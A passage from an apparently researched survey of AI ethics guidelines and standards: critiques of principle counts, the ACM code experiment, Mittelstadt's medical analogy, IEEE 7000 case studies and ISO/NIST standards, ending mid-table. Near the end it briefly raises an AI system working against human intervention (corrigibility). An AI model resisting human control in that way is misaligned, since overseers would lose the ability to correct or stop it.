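The counts are good evidence about vocabulary but much weaker evidence of agreement, as Jobin and colleagues warned. They found that writers who ask for transparency want companies to disclose very different things, including source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, the laws that apply and investments in AI. The maker of the hiring assistant could satisfy one of these demands by telling applicants that software will rank them, but another only by publishing its source code.

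Sometimes two documents use the same word, such as "privacy", for nearly opposite policies, and a count of principles records them as agreeing. In an example that Corrêa and colleagues take from Fjeld's study, a Chinese white paper of 2018 allowed for AI to gather more information about people than they had consented to give, without treating this as a breach of privacy. An Indian discussion paper called for much greater public awareness of data collection so that people could consent properly.

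*From What to How* (2019) calls the consensus fragile because the lists have gaps and use slightly different terms, which makes it hard to guarantee that everyone means the same thing. Ienca and Vayena (2020), who had earlier mapped the field with Jobin, mapped it again for the Council of Europe and still described the agreement that AI should be ethical as "apparent".

Principles also conflict with each other, which cannot be seen by counting how many guidelines include each one. Many guidelines call for larger and more varied data sets to reduce bias, and many call for people to have control over their own data. A company that wants to know whether its AI assistant marks down disabled applicants needs to know which applicants are disabled, and some of them will prefer not to say. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents do not make clear which principle should take priority.

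The documents are also not independent. The EU's expert group drew on AI4People, which had drawn on earlier lists such as Asilomar's and the IEEE's. Jobin's sample includes all four, and it includes the IEEE's report twice, as version 2 and as the First Edition. IBM, Intel and Microsoft each appear twice. When one organization borrows a principle from another, their agreement shows that the borrower found the principle acceptable, but not that it reached the same idea independently. Some of the convergence must come from borrowing, although the studies give no way to tell how much.

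The emphasis also shifts quickly. Corrêa and colleagues report that fairness, reliability and dignity ranked highest in 2014, when transparency was not in the top ten. Accountability ranked first in 2017 and transparency in 2018. They link these changes to news events such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over political advertising and the first death caused by a self-driving car. The early figures rest on few documents, since nearly two-thirds of the 200 date from 2017 to 2019. Still, if the ranking can change within a year or two, it is a poor guide to what people value most.

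### Whose guidelines the researchers read

The samples lean heavily towards rich countries. Of Jobin's 84 documents, 20 came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. None came from an African or South American country, except through international organisations. The team could only include documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

Corrêa's team, most of whom worked in Brazil, set out to correct this. They more than doubled the sample, to 200 documents from 37 countries, and read Portuguese and Spanish as well as English, French and German. The result was much the same, with 58 documents from the United States, 24 from the United Kingdom, 11 from China, and one each from India and the whole of Africa. The team put this down partly to the languages they read and partly to the kind of document they looked for. They cite a review which found that 17 of the African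 Union's 55 member states had data protection laws, but a study of published principles leaves out countries that have only passed laws.

Every document also counts once, whoever wrote it, so a text that 193 governments adopted has the same weight as one from Sage, an accounting software company.

*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic papers, complicates the idea that each region has its own ethics. Of the 110 papers that referred to guidelines, more than half cited European ones (including the EU's data protection regulation, which is a law), and only 26% cited the Chinese government's. Thirty-seven cited Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, more than cited the Chinese government. Scholars may cite a text to disagree with it, so these counts measure how well known the European documents are, not whether anyone in China follows them.

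### From principles to duties

Counting duties is one way around the vagueness of principles. In *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) examined 11 sets of AI rules from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. Their team tagged every provision by type of requirement and sorted the types under the OECD's five principles.

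The seven had different priorities, and all could endorse the OECD's list while keeping them. Accountability made up over 40% of the requirements in the EU's AI Act and over 30% of those in the United States. China devoted over 30% to fairness, the largest share of the seven. Safety made up about a fifth everywhere, and transparency exceeded 25% outside the three big economic powers. Inclusive growth had the smallest share, reaching its highest level, slightly over 10%, in the United States.

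These shares depend on how the requirements were sorted as well as on the rules themselves. They are also a rough measure of priority, since a ban on social scoring and a duty to keep records each count as one requirement. But counting requirements has an advantage over counting words, because a requirement specifies something that somebody must do. Fritz and Giardini found that even governments pursuing the same principle choose different means. For transparency, some give people a right to information, some make companies publish it, and some want watermarks on AI-generated content.

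Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of the AI ethics documents they reviewed as soft law, which creates no legal obligation, and found practical tools for developers in only 2%. Even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules.

### An experiment with the ACM code

Guidelines without legal force could still work by persuasion. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the large professional society for computing. The ACM had just updated its code for the first time since 1992 and described it as a basis for ethical decision-making.

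The participants were 63 American software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others learned only that the culture was based on "strong ethical standards".

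All participants then judged eleven situations, most of which the researchers had adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. The situations included deciding how much user data to collect, whether to report a problem and how honest to be with a customer. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the eleven answers, among students or professionals. In one situation, where a developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office, 84% of the professionals chose to stay late, with or without the code. In a comment to NC State (2018), the university where the team worked, Murphy-Hill called a robust code "an admirable thing for ACM to do" but said the team could not find any effect.

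Hagendorff summarises this experiment as showing that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero", which goes well beyond the evidence. The experiment had only 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other. With groups of that size, the code would have had to shift the share choosing an answer by roughly 27 percentage points to give a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. A code that changed the mind of one developer in ten would be well worth having, and this experiment would probably have missed it. On a question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose the first answer, compared with 50% of those without it. But over eleven questions and two sets of participants, one 21-point gap can easily arise by chance, so it isn't evidence that the code works either.

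The comparison was also demanding, because the control group had just read that their employer cared about ethics. The experiment therefore measured what the text of the code adds to a general appeal, not whether having a code is better than saying nothing about ethics. Participants ticked boxes about an imaginary company, with no boss, deadline or colleagues to consult. According to Communications of the ACM, the principles in the ACM's code are meant to guide deliberation and are not rules to "follow unthinkingly". A programmer who spent six months arguing with colleagues about the code might be affected in ways that someone who read it once would not.

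McNamara and colleagues did find one difference, between students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards and those who did not. One situation in the study resembled the scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Among the professionals, only one of whom mentioned the scandal, 42 of 105 chose to write the software, although 100 of the 105 also said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

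The researchers suggest that a story about consequences may work better than a principle. But the study did not randomly assign which students knew about the Volkswagen case. Students who follow such news may already be more scrupulous, or they may have learned from it mainly that the company had to pay about $30 billion. An experiment that gave half the participants the code and the other half the story would help settle the question.

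In earlier research in other fields, several studies of simulated business decisions found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites may explain the difference. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that a code did have an effect where organisations enforced it and made it part of their culture. McNamara and colleagues supplied the code without any enforcement, so if this explanation is right, their null result is to be expected.

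### Mittelstadt's argument from medicine

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the most influential argument against relying on principles. It argues that principles work in medicine because of the conditions around them, and that AI development lacks four of the most important of those conditions. This is a reply to supporters who say that the success of principles in medicine suggests they will succeed in AI. The EU's expert group and AI4People both took their principles largely from medical ethics, which has used four for decades: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice.

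1. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers have no equivalent of a patient. Their companies owe their main duty to shareholders, and the people whom a system affects may want the opposite of what its buyer wants.
2. Medicine has a long professional history that has produced detailed norms of good conduct, often after terrible failures. AI developers come from many disciplines, may never see the people they harm, and have no comparable account of what a good developer does.
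3. Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees, licensing and the discussion of precedents. For AI, methods of designing with values in mind exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, where nobody is losing money while the ethicist thinks.
4. A negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice claim. A software engineer usually needs no licence, and the worst that the ACM or the IEEE can do is expel a member, who may carry on working.

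Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on principles does not ensure ethical AI, and may hide "deep political and normative disagreement". Philosophers call concepts like fairness and dignity "essentially contested" because people hold rival views of them sincerely and for good reasons. A committee can agree on the word because it leaves developers to choose between those views on their own.

Mittelstadt uses the term "value alignment" in the first premise, in an unusual sense, to mean a profession's alignment with the interests of the people it serves. In the hiring example, a developer who acted like a doctor would refuse to ship an assistant that was unfair to applicants, even though the employer was paying for it. Nothing in a developer's contract or training requires this. Mittelstadt adds that people should not have to depend on a developer's conscience or a company's fear of bad publicity.

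### Replies to Mittelstadt

Most replies to Mittelstadt's "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI" accept that claim but disagree about how much principles can do when combined with other measures.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) cites Mittelstadt's criticism and then uses the principles as standards for internal audits. If a company has declared that its AI will avoid reinforcing unfair bias, its internal auditors can treat such bias as a risk and test for it before release. For the hiring assistant, they might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and report to managers that the assistant preferred the man in 14% of cases and the woman in 3%. The principle does not specify which test to run, but auditors would have less basis for holding managers accountable without it.

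This answers part of the third premise. It does little about the fourth, since the company chooses the principle, decides what it means, employs the auditors and can release the product anyway. Outside auditors would help with the last two problems, but somebody would still have to decide between equal shares and equal chances.

*From What to How* defends shared principles on more modest grounds, arguing that designing AI together would be harder without a common framework. This limited claim seems right. A lawyer, an engineer and a union representative who meet to discuss the assistant will probably make more progress if all three expect "fairness" to be on the agenda.

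The second premise is open to another reading, since medicine did not always have its norms either. The American Medical Association's first code, of 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. On this reading, AI is at an early stage, and its principles may in time gain the institutions they need. But the medical precedents also support Mittelstadt, because the Belmont Report's short list of principles was backed by a 1974 law on research. It would also be better to set up institutions for AI before a scandal occurs.

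The first premise is weaker for some uses of AI than for others. A doctor who consults a diagnostic system still owes the patient the same duty and can ignore the system. Mittelstadt answers that as software takes over more of the judgement, the risk moves from the licensed doctor to the unlicensed developer, so developers of high-risk systems might need licences too. In hiring, no professional owes the applicant a comparable duty, since a recruiter works for the employer.

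Events since 2019 bear mainly on the fourth premise. In Europe, several of the expert group's demands became legal duties in the AI Act, although Mittelstadt, like Hagendorff, had worried that voluntary principles give policymakers a reason not to regulate. This is the clearest case of AI principles leading to something enforceable, and it fits Mittelstadt's conclusion because the change came from a law.

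### Guideline texts in the training of AI systems

McNamara's experiment and Mittelstadt's argument both concern how a text affects people. A developer can also use the text directly on the AI system, which doesn't depend on engineers remembering it.

In 2023 Anthropic published the "constitution" it used to train its language model Claude, a list of short principles, some of which paraphrased the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. During training, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a given principle, for example the less discriminatory of the two. Claude then learned from those choices. A declaration that governments had written for states thus helped shape a commercial product, although no law required it.

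Anthropic replaced this list in January 2026 with a much longer document in its own words. The new constitution relies less on separate rules and more on explaining to the model why the company wants it to behave in certain ways. When its aims conflict, it generally gives priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. This priority is closer to what the IEEE's committee on general AI wanted in 2016 than to anything in the Universal Declaration.

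Using a text in training does not show that the model follows it. The Universal Declaration does not specify what equal treatment requires when 20% of the women and 40% of the men are suitable, so the developer or the model has to decide, just as an engineer would. The developer also chooses which articles to use and how to paraphrase them.

Researchers can test a model more thoroughly than a person. They can present the same dilemma a thousand times, in twenty languages, with and without the guideline text, and so detect far smaller effects than McNamara and colleagues could have found with 105 professionals. But they need to choose the test carefully. If they ask a model whether applicants over fifty deserve equal treatment, the answer will almost certainly be yes, much as 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethics mattered. A better test would have the model rank 300 CVs, then change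 only the graduation years and check whether the shortlist changes.

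## IEEE 7000 and the step from values to engineering requirements, 2021

In 2019, when Mittelstadt complained that AI had few tested methods for turning principles into practice, an IEEE working group had already spent three years writing such a method. According to IEEE (2021), the project began in June 2016, alongside Ethically Aligned Design, and IEEE's standards board approved the result, IEEE 7000, on 16 June 2021. The magazine Technology and Society reported that the standard took seven drafts, three ballots and replies to more than a thousand comments.

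An organisation that follows IEEE 7000 identifies which values matter for a particular product, ranks them and turns them into requirements that engineers can implement. The standard does not prescribe the values. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems in Vienna, wrote the early drafts and served as the working group's vice-chair. She calls the method value-based engineering. She and her doctoral students have also done much of the research on how well it works, so independent evidence is scarce.

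### The case against starting from a list

*From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021) compares two voice assistants to show what lists of values leave out. In 2017, when an American user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa answered that it wished it had arms to cuddle them. The Russian company Yandex's assistant answered the same remark with "No one said life is a fun event". The developers chose between compassion and toughness, perhaps without noticing, and the choice could affect how children who grow up with the device deal with sadness. Neither value is among the usual demands for transparency, privacy and so on, so a company could meet all of those demands without ever discussing this choice. Spiekermann still wants engineers to meet them, as a kind of basic hygiene.

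Spiekermann also objects that a list of values steers people's attention. Students in Vienna analysed an app that would track older customers around a clothes shop so that staff could help them. One group first read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group read no list, visited the shop, talked to customers and concluded that help mattered most. Spiekermann attributes the difference to the list, but the visit alone could explain it, since only the second group had met any customers.

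Another worry about the group that went to the shop is that older customers who want help finding a jacket may not have thought about what else the shop could do with a record of their movements. Spiekermann replies that the company considers law and human rights later, when it ranks the values, and that privacy then ends up above help. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) are more cautious in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, where they write that privacy might move above help, or at least rank high enough for the system to comply with the law. The process therefore still uses lists, and the standard has an annex of "typical ethical values". Spiekermann disagrees with the writers of lists mostly about order, since she wants designers to talk to people first and then use a list to check what they found.

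### Terms and processes

The standard has its own terms for getting from a value to a product. The clothes shop example shows how the main ones fit together, although its two-minute limit is only illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | In the clothes shop |
|---|---|---|
| Core value | A value that is central for this system in its setting | Help |
| Value demonstrator | A way in which the core value shows itself, or something that undermines it | A customer quickly gets hold of a sales assistant |
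| Ethical value requirement | Something the organisation or the system must do to serve a relevant value | Staff reach a customer who asks for help within two minutes |
| Value disposition | A feature of the system that helps or hinders a value | A big green button in the app that summons staff |

An ethical value requirement can apply to the organisation, the technology or both. If the shop has too few staff, for example, pressing the green button will not bring anyone within two minutes, so the managers have to hire more people.

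IEEE 7000 has five processes, which Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, summarises. Together with Spiekermann and Winkler's account of the paperwork, they look roughly like this:

| Process | What the team does | What it leaves on file |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and context exploration | Describes how the system will work, where, and whom it will affect | A concept of operations, a list of stakeholders, a description of the data flows |
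| Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation | Collects values from stakeholders, groups them around core values and ranks these | The ranking, with the names of the executives who back it |
| Ethical requirements definition | Turns the values into ethical value requirements, and these into system requirements | A Value Register that numbers every link from value to requirement, with thresholds where possible |
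| Ethical risk-based design | Looks for threats to each requirement and chooses a control, meaning a remedy, for each | The threats, the controls and the risk that remains |
| Transparency management | Keeps and shares the records throughout the project | A trail that shows who decided what, and why |

A "Value Lead", who needs some knowledge of both moral philosophy and engineering, guides the team through this process. The Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", because engineers and managers are supposed to share that responsibility.

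Spiekermann and Winkler say that an organisation must also meet certain conditions, such as including a wide group of stakeholders and setting aside enough time and money. The international edition of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), uses weaker wording. It presents the conditions as policies that make the standard easier to apply, in an introduction that is not formally part of the standard. A company that gave its team too little time would go against the intent of these conditions but would not breach that passage.

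### A telemedicine start-up, from a value to a check

Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) tested the method on a start-up in Vienna while the standard was still a draft. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* describes the test, which is one of the most detailed published cases. The start-up's service would let patients talk to a general practitioner by video. The doctor would give a first opinion and refer them to a specialist whom other doctors had recommended.

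The team began with the context of use and listed 20 kinds of stakeholder. Some would use the service directly, such as students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam. Others would not use it but could be harmed by it, such as young doctors whose reputations were too slight to earn a good rating. The team also had to look at outside suppliers, because patients would blame the start-up if its cloud provider leaked their records.

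The company's business plan had named 12 values, including efficiency and convenience. Stakeholder representatives identified 467 possible effects on values, 253 good and 214 bad. Sorting these took several days and produced 14 groups, each around a core value. The researchers chose the core values mainly by how often people had mentioned them. They warn that a rarely mentioned value may matter more, and rely on the expert who does the sorting to notice when one does.

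The next step in IEEE 7000 is to rank the values using seven criteria. Stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, the organisation should not use people merely as a means, and its leaders should be able to answer for the ranking by their own moral maxims. The other four criteria concern the organisation's stated principles, its business mission, the environment and existing ethical guidelines.

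The researchers advised the chief executive to put knowledge first. Doctors would then use the platform to help each other with difficult cases, which would require sharing a lot of patient data and protecting it very well. He put equality first instead, which pointed to a lean help desk that would store little data and quickly pass any patient, insured or not, to a good specialist. Both products seem able to pass all seven criteria, though they are quite different.

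The ranking draws on the German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist whatever anyone thinks of them and that some are naturally higher than others. Spiekermann and Winkler rank respect above efficiency, for instance, because efficiency is good only as a means to something else. A patient in pain might disagree, and Scheler's order gives little help in choosing between equality and knowledge. If Gabriel is right that reasonable people disagree about morality, a fair procedure for choosing matters more than a theory of which value is higher. Spiekermann and Winkler want stakeholders to consent to the ranking, but in this case the chief executive made the choice.

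For equality, they give the value, something that would undermine it, and a design decision. A matching requirement and check might look like this.

| Link in the chain | Telemedicine platform |
|---|---|
| Core value | Equality: every patient can reach a good specialist, whatever their income or insurance |
| Value demonstrator (negative) | A doctor who sees that a caller is uninsured takes less care |
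| Ethical value requirement | Doctors refer insured and uninsured patients with similar complaints at similar rates, within five percentage points |
| Value disposition | The doctor's screen does not show insurance status |
| Check | Compare the referral rates every quarter |

Suppose that in one quarter 400 insured and 100 uninsured patients call with similar complaints, and the doctors refer 240 of the insured (60%) and 45 of the uninsured (45%). The gap is 15 points, so the platform fails the check, even though the engineers followed the design exactly. Perhaps patients mention their insurance during the call, or some decline a referral they can't afford. A threat analysis might have predicted either, and the remedy could be a rule about what doctors may ask or a list of specialists who charge less. The check also requires the company to keep data on insurance, although a lean help desk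 was appealing because it would store as little data as possible.

Hiding patients' insurance status also achieves nothing if specialists then turn them away. Spiekermann and Winkler derive five example requirements from the value of equality and describe all five as organisational. The start-up would have had to recruit specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price, which no software could do.

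Privacy needed a more rigorous process. If a breach could seriously harm people or break the law, the team estimates the damage, examines each realistic threat and chooses a control to match. Most other requirements need only ordinary software development with some thought about what might go wrong.

The chief executive heard the results a year into the project and did not welcome them. The stand-ins had warned that rating one another could make doctors competitive and dishonest, and that the service depended on doctors' support. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, but they declined to cooperate, and he gave up the idea of ranking doctors. The analysis had found a real weakness, although a few frank conversations with doctors might have found it too. The stand-ins seem to have been mostly university students, because the 2022 article credits students with identifying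 the platform's values. This falls short of the standard's idea of consulting the people a system affects.

### Why three moral theories?

IEEE 7000 draws heavily on value sensitive design, an older method that researchers around Batya Friedman developed from the 1990s. It doesn't commit designers to any moral theory. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, many of them simply list benefits and harms, which makes them utilitarians without having decided to be. IEEE 7000 has teams ask three questions instead, each from a different theory:

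- **Consequences (utilitarianism).** What good and bad effects would the system have, on everyone it touches, if people used it on a large scale?
- **Virtue.** What would it do to people's characters in the long run?
- **Duty.** Which of the values at stake are so important, by the team members' own principles, that society should preserve them?

For the hiring assistant, the question about consequences would quickly bring up time saved and applicants wrongly rejected. The question about virtue might lead someone to point out that a recruiter who only confirms rankings will get worse at judging people. The question about duty might prompt someone to ask whether any applicant should be rejected without a person reading their application. A team that only added up benefits and harms could easily miss the last two concerns, since neither appears as a loss in the company's figures.

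All three theories are Western. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that other traditions have close equivalents, such as the *junzi*, the person of good character in Confucian ethics. They also want teams to add a fourth question from the philosophy or religion of the place where they deploy a system. But the theories only help people notice values. When values conflict, the theories lead to different answers about what to do, and the team has to use the ranking to decide.

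### Bednar's studies of students

Kathrin Bednar, one of Spiekermann's doctoral students, tested whether the three questions add anything to an ordinary product plan. *Bridging ethics and technology design* (Bednar, 2023) reports three rounds of tests, all with master's students of information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business.

In 2017, 12 students worked on an app that assigns jobs to bicycle couriers and 24 on a smart teddy bear that talks to children. In 2018, 35 students, nearly all in pairs, worked on the telemedicine platform after its chief executive presented it to them. Everyone first wrote a technology roadmap, a standard plan of a product's features, and then analysed the product from the three ethical perspectives. Bednar and her helpers sorted the resulting 2,119 ideas by the values they expressed.

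The roadmaps dealt mostly with technical and economic values, and the ethical analyses added individual and social ones, along with many possible harms. The question about consequences produced many varied ideas. The question about virtue drew attention to character traits and, in the telemedicine case, led to the most original ideas. The question about duty largely confirmed values already raised by the others, with an emphasis on social ones. This is partly because Spiekermann and Winkler word the duty question to refer back to the values already found.

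Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that value-based engineering detects ten times as many harms as ordinary development, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Students had to list product features in the roadmap task and harms in the ethical analysis, so the analysis was bound to produce more harms. They also did the analysis second, when they knew the product better. To show that moral theory makes the difference, Bednar would have needed a comparison group asked simply to list everything that could go wrong.

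The study has other limits. The students came from one programme at one university, had a technical and business background, and were about 24 years old on average. No couriers, children or patients took part. In 2017, some students switched groups without telling anyone, which left the groups unequal. Spiekermann, who had drafted the standard, helped code the ideas, although Bednar checked how closely the coders agreed and settled differences by discussion.

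After listing all those harms, the students had to decide whether they would invest in the product. They remained optimistic and largely ignored their own objections, which Bednar calls a pro-technology bias. In 2021 she repeated part of the study with 31 new students, each using only one theory, to check whether doing three analyses in a row had affected such decisions. Under value-based engineering, a team should seriously consider not building a product at all. If people who have just written down the harms still want to invest, a team whose salaries depend on the product is unlikely to be stricter.

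### What a full register proves

A company that has followed IEEE 7000 can show that it consulted stakeholders, ranked values, wrote requirements and looked for threats. Its design process is then aligned with the values that stakeholders named, in the order that managers chose and within limits set by law and existing guidelines. Following the standard does not establish that the finished product behaves in line with those values. According to its abstract, the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy.

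The register still improves on the EU group's ALTAI, which two makers of hiring assistants with conflicting definitions of fairness could complete equally well. Under IEEE 7000, the definition, its threshold and the name of the executive who chose it should all be on file, so a rejected applicant's lawyer would know what to challenge. A tester can also measure the product against the threshold, but the company sets that threshold, and a careless company could choose one the product already meets. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which compares several frameworks, describes the IEEE 7000 series as highly centred on developers and argues that voluntary frameworks may be too weak against systemic risks because nobody can enforce them.

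There is little evidence that the method leads to better products. Winkler, who belonged to the working group and wrote a thesis under Spiekermann, points out that nobody has developed the same software twice, once with such a method and once without. There are only a few case studies, in which it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of a motivated client. In one, the technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann in an interview that he estimated the method would change "80–85%" of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. His estimate is a measure of effort more than of results.

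Winkler also ran an experiment on turning values into requirements. Participants who started from the kind of values IEEE 7000 uses wrote fewer functional requirements, which specify what a system should do, than those who started from goals or ordinary user requirements. This may be a weakness in a method meant to connect ethics with engineering. It may also be because much of what is needed to uphold a value, such as hiring more staff, has nothing to do with software.

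Spiekermann accepts that nobody can measure ethical success precisely. A security breach that didn't happen leaves no trace, and no instrument can measure whether a platform promotes knowledge. In their 2020 article, she and Winkler recommend collecting people's experiences of the product and watching for new harms after launch. They also argue that engineers who follow the process in good faith deserve to be called ethical, and that the register is objective proof of their intent. This last claim goes too far, since people can fill in a register cynically. The more modest claim that people take more care over a decision when they have to sign it holds up well. If nobody on a project will sign a design choice, that is a good reason to reconsider it.

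### Behaviour that nobody designed

IEEE approved the standard about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The text explicitly covers AI systems, and its table of contents lists a two-page annex on controlling them. But the chain from value to disposition works best if engineers decide what the system does.

If the telemedicine start-up tried again today, it might use a language model for the first conversation with a patient. Engineers could withhold the patient's insurance status from the model, as they did from the doctor. But if the patient mentioned having lost a job, the model might be slightly more likely to suggest rest and a hot drink instead of a specialist, a tendency learned from human writing that nobody deliberately built in. The engineers can instruct the model to treat everyone alike or train it further, but they can't tell from the design whether this has worked. They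 have to test it, for instance by comparing the model's answers with and without the remark about the job. The requirement and the threshold would be as useful as before, but testing would matter far more than the design decision.

Open-ended use poses a different problem, because the process begins with a context and a list of stakeholders. A general-purpose model has thousands of contexts, and almost everyone is a stakeholder. In 2020, Spiekermann and Winkler considered a similar problem with computer vision, which can help find tumours or aim drones. They recommended analysing the context as early as possible, and at the latest when someone trains or applies the technology for a known industry.

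For a language model, that leaves most of the work to the firm that builds a product on it. This is partly reasonable, since the start-up knows its patients and the model's maker does not, but the start-up has the least power over the model. Value-based engineering calls for partners who open their systems to inspection, and Spiekermann and Winkler doubted that a company with a budget for five people could control even its supplier of video calls. A supplier of language models may also replace the model with a newer version, and the old test results may then no longer hold.

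### Adoption by ISO, and use since 2025

ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 through a fast-track procedure and published it in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. This gave it the standing of an ISO/IEC standard without changing IEEE's text. It guides the design of a particular system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard for a whole organisation.

No revision is under way. IEEE lists the standard as active and shows no current projects for the working group responsible for it. IEEE reviews each standard at least every ten years, so a new edition that deals properly with language models might not appear until 2031.

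Supporters have tried to extend the method without changing the standard's text. Werner (2025), in *Researchers Present Value-Based Engineering Solution to EU AI Act Compliance Challenges*, reports that Lukas Madl, Soner Bargu and Mert Cuhadaroglu proposed it in a paper for a 2025 conference in Vienna as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, for both general-purpose AI and high-risk systems. They argue that the Act leaves developers unsure how to meet its demands on fundamental rights and risk, and that a structured process of consulting stakeholders would fill the gap. That is plausible for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, which have an identifiable use and set of people to consult. Madl runs a firm that advises companies on this kind of work, and Werner writes for one of its partners.

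The Austrian consultancy msg Plaut has used IEEE 7000 on a business system with an AI-powered assistant for the country's largest private education provider. Svenja Schröder, the consultancy's head of requirements engineering, describes the project in IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*. She describes a series of workshops that revealed risks early and helped win the trust of the client's works council. The client valued the chance to voice worries and wishes in them. Schröder gives no figures on how the assistant behaves.

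## Management and risk standards from ISO, NIST and the European bodies, 2022 to 2026

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, reviews and records that a company or public body uses to manage its work on AI. Under the scope statement in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), any organisation that provides or uses AI products can apply the standard, so both the maker of the hiring assistant and the employer that buys it could seek a certificate.

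### What an auditor checks

An auditor from a certification firm compares what the organisation does with what the standard requires, largely by reading records and talking to staff. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* page for the standard lists the usual records, including an AI policy, a risk assessment with a plan for treating the risks, impact assessments, evidence that staff are competent, monitoring logs, and reports from internal audits and management reviews.

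The organisation sets its own objectives. Top managers are responsible for this, according to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. ISO/IEC says the standard helps an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" and meet its obligations to others. The organisation's conduct therefore has to align with a mixture of the law, other people's expectations and the objectives its managers chose.

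Suppose the maker of the hiring assistant sets an objective of advancing women at least 70% as often as men. It measures the ratio every quarter, finds 0.72, discusses the result at a management review and records the objective as met. An auditor would find the management system in order, although the product falls short of the four-fifths threshold and may be rejecting suitable women for having taken maternity leave. A rival that aimed for 0.9 and reached 0.85 would have to explain a shortfall, even though its assistant treats women better.

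The auditor also doesn't normally test the assistant by running 300 CVs through it. Because the organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers, a certificate for one division is no evidence about a model from another. A certificate is still useful to outsiders because, if the assistant turns out to mark down women, the records should show who assessed that risk and who accepted it, and the standard requires the company to correct the fault.

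### Ethics, impact and control in ISO's other texts

ISO and IEC have also published a technical report on values themselves, TR 24368, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of ethical and societal concerns* (2022). Technical reports inform readers and contain no requirements. The contents page lists virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology, the three theories behind IEEE 7000. It also lists themes such as professional responsibility and "promotion of human values", which are headings from Fjeld's count of 36 guidelines. ISO's experts probably took them from there, which would make a tally of earlier guidelines a source for a later one.

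NorwAI, a Norwegian research centre, notes in its summary of the report that ethical concerns can arise even when a system works flawlessly, which may be the report's most useful point. An obvious example is an assistant that perfectly predicts whom past managers would have hired.

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that standards bodies confine rights and ethics to reports like this one because people doubt the bodies' democratic legitimacy. That slightly overstates the case, since ISO/IEC's management standard includes an assessment of each system's impact, including its fairness. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on how to do this assessment. The organisation describes the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies which individuals and groups could gain or lose, and repeats the assessment when something important changes.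 The maker of the hiring assistant might foresee that an employer will use it to pick staff for redundancy. But ISO/IEC 42005 sets no level of harm at which a company has to withdraw a product, so the managers decide that too.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, deals with controllability, the ability of a person or another system to step in and change what an AI system is doing. It covers how an operator learns what state the system is in, how control passes between them, what resources the transfer takes and how engineers can test it. If a nurse takes over from a care robot that is lifting a resident out of the bath, she needs to know how much weight it is bearing, and the robot has to keep holding the resident until she has a firm grip. This is much more concrete than the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act. However, the specification covers the means of intervening,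 not whether the system would work against them, which the IEEE's committee on general AI discussed under the term corrigibility.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment on generative AI, would add alignment to ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary. It describes AI alignment as the effort to ensure that the use and outcomes of AI systems are "aligned with the values and expectations of humans" and with aims that put people first. It calls the part of this effort that puts safeguards into the system and its use "safety alignment". National bodies voted on the draft until November 2025, and the European version is due in March 2027.

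The description appears in an explanatory clause, outside the numbered definitions, although the same draft formally defines "token", "prompt" and "attention". It is circular and leaves open which humans count. It also covers only use and outcomes, so it would fit a model that has bad goals but has not yet caused harm.

### NIST's framework and its advice on trade-offs

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four functions. In 2025, the Trump administration instructed NIST to revise it.

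| Function | What the organisation does | For the hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|
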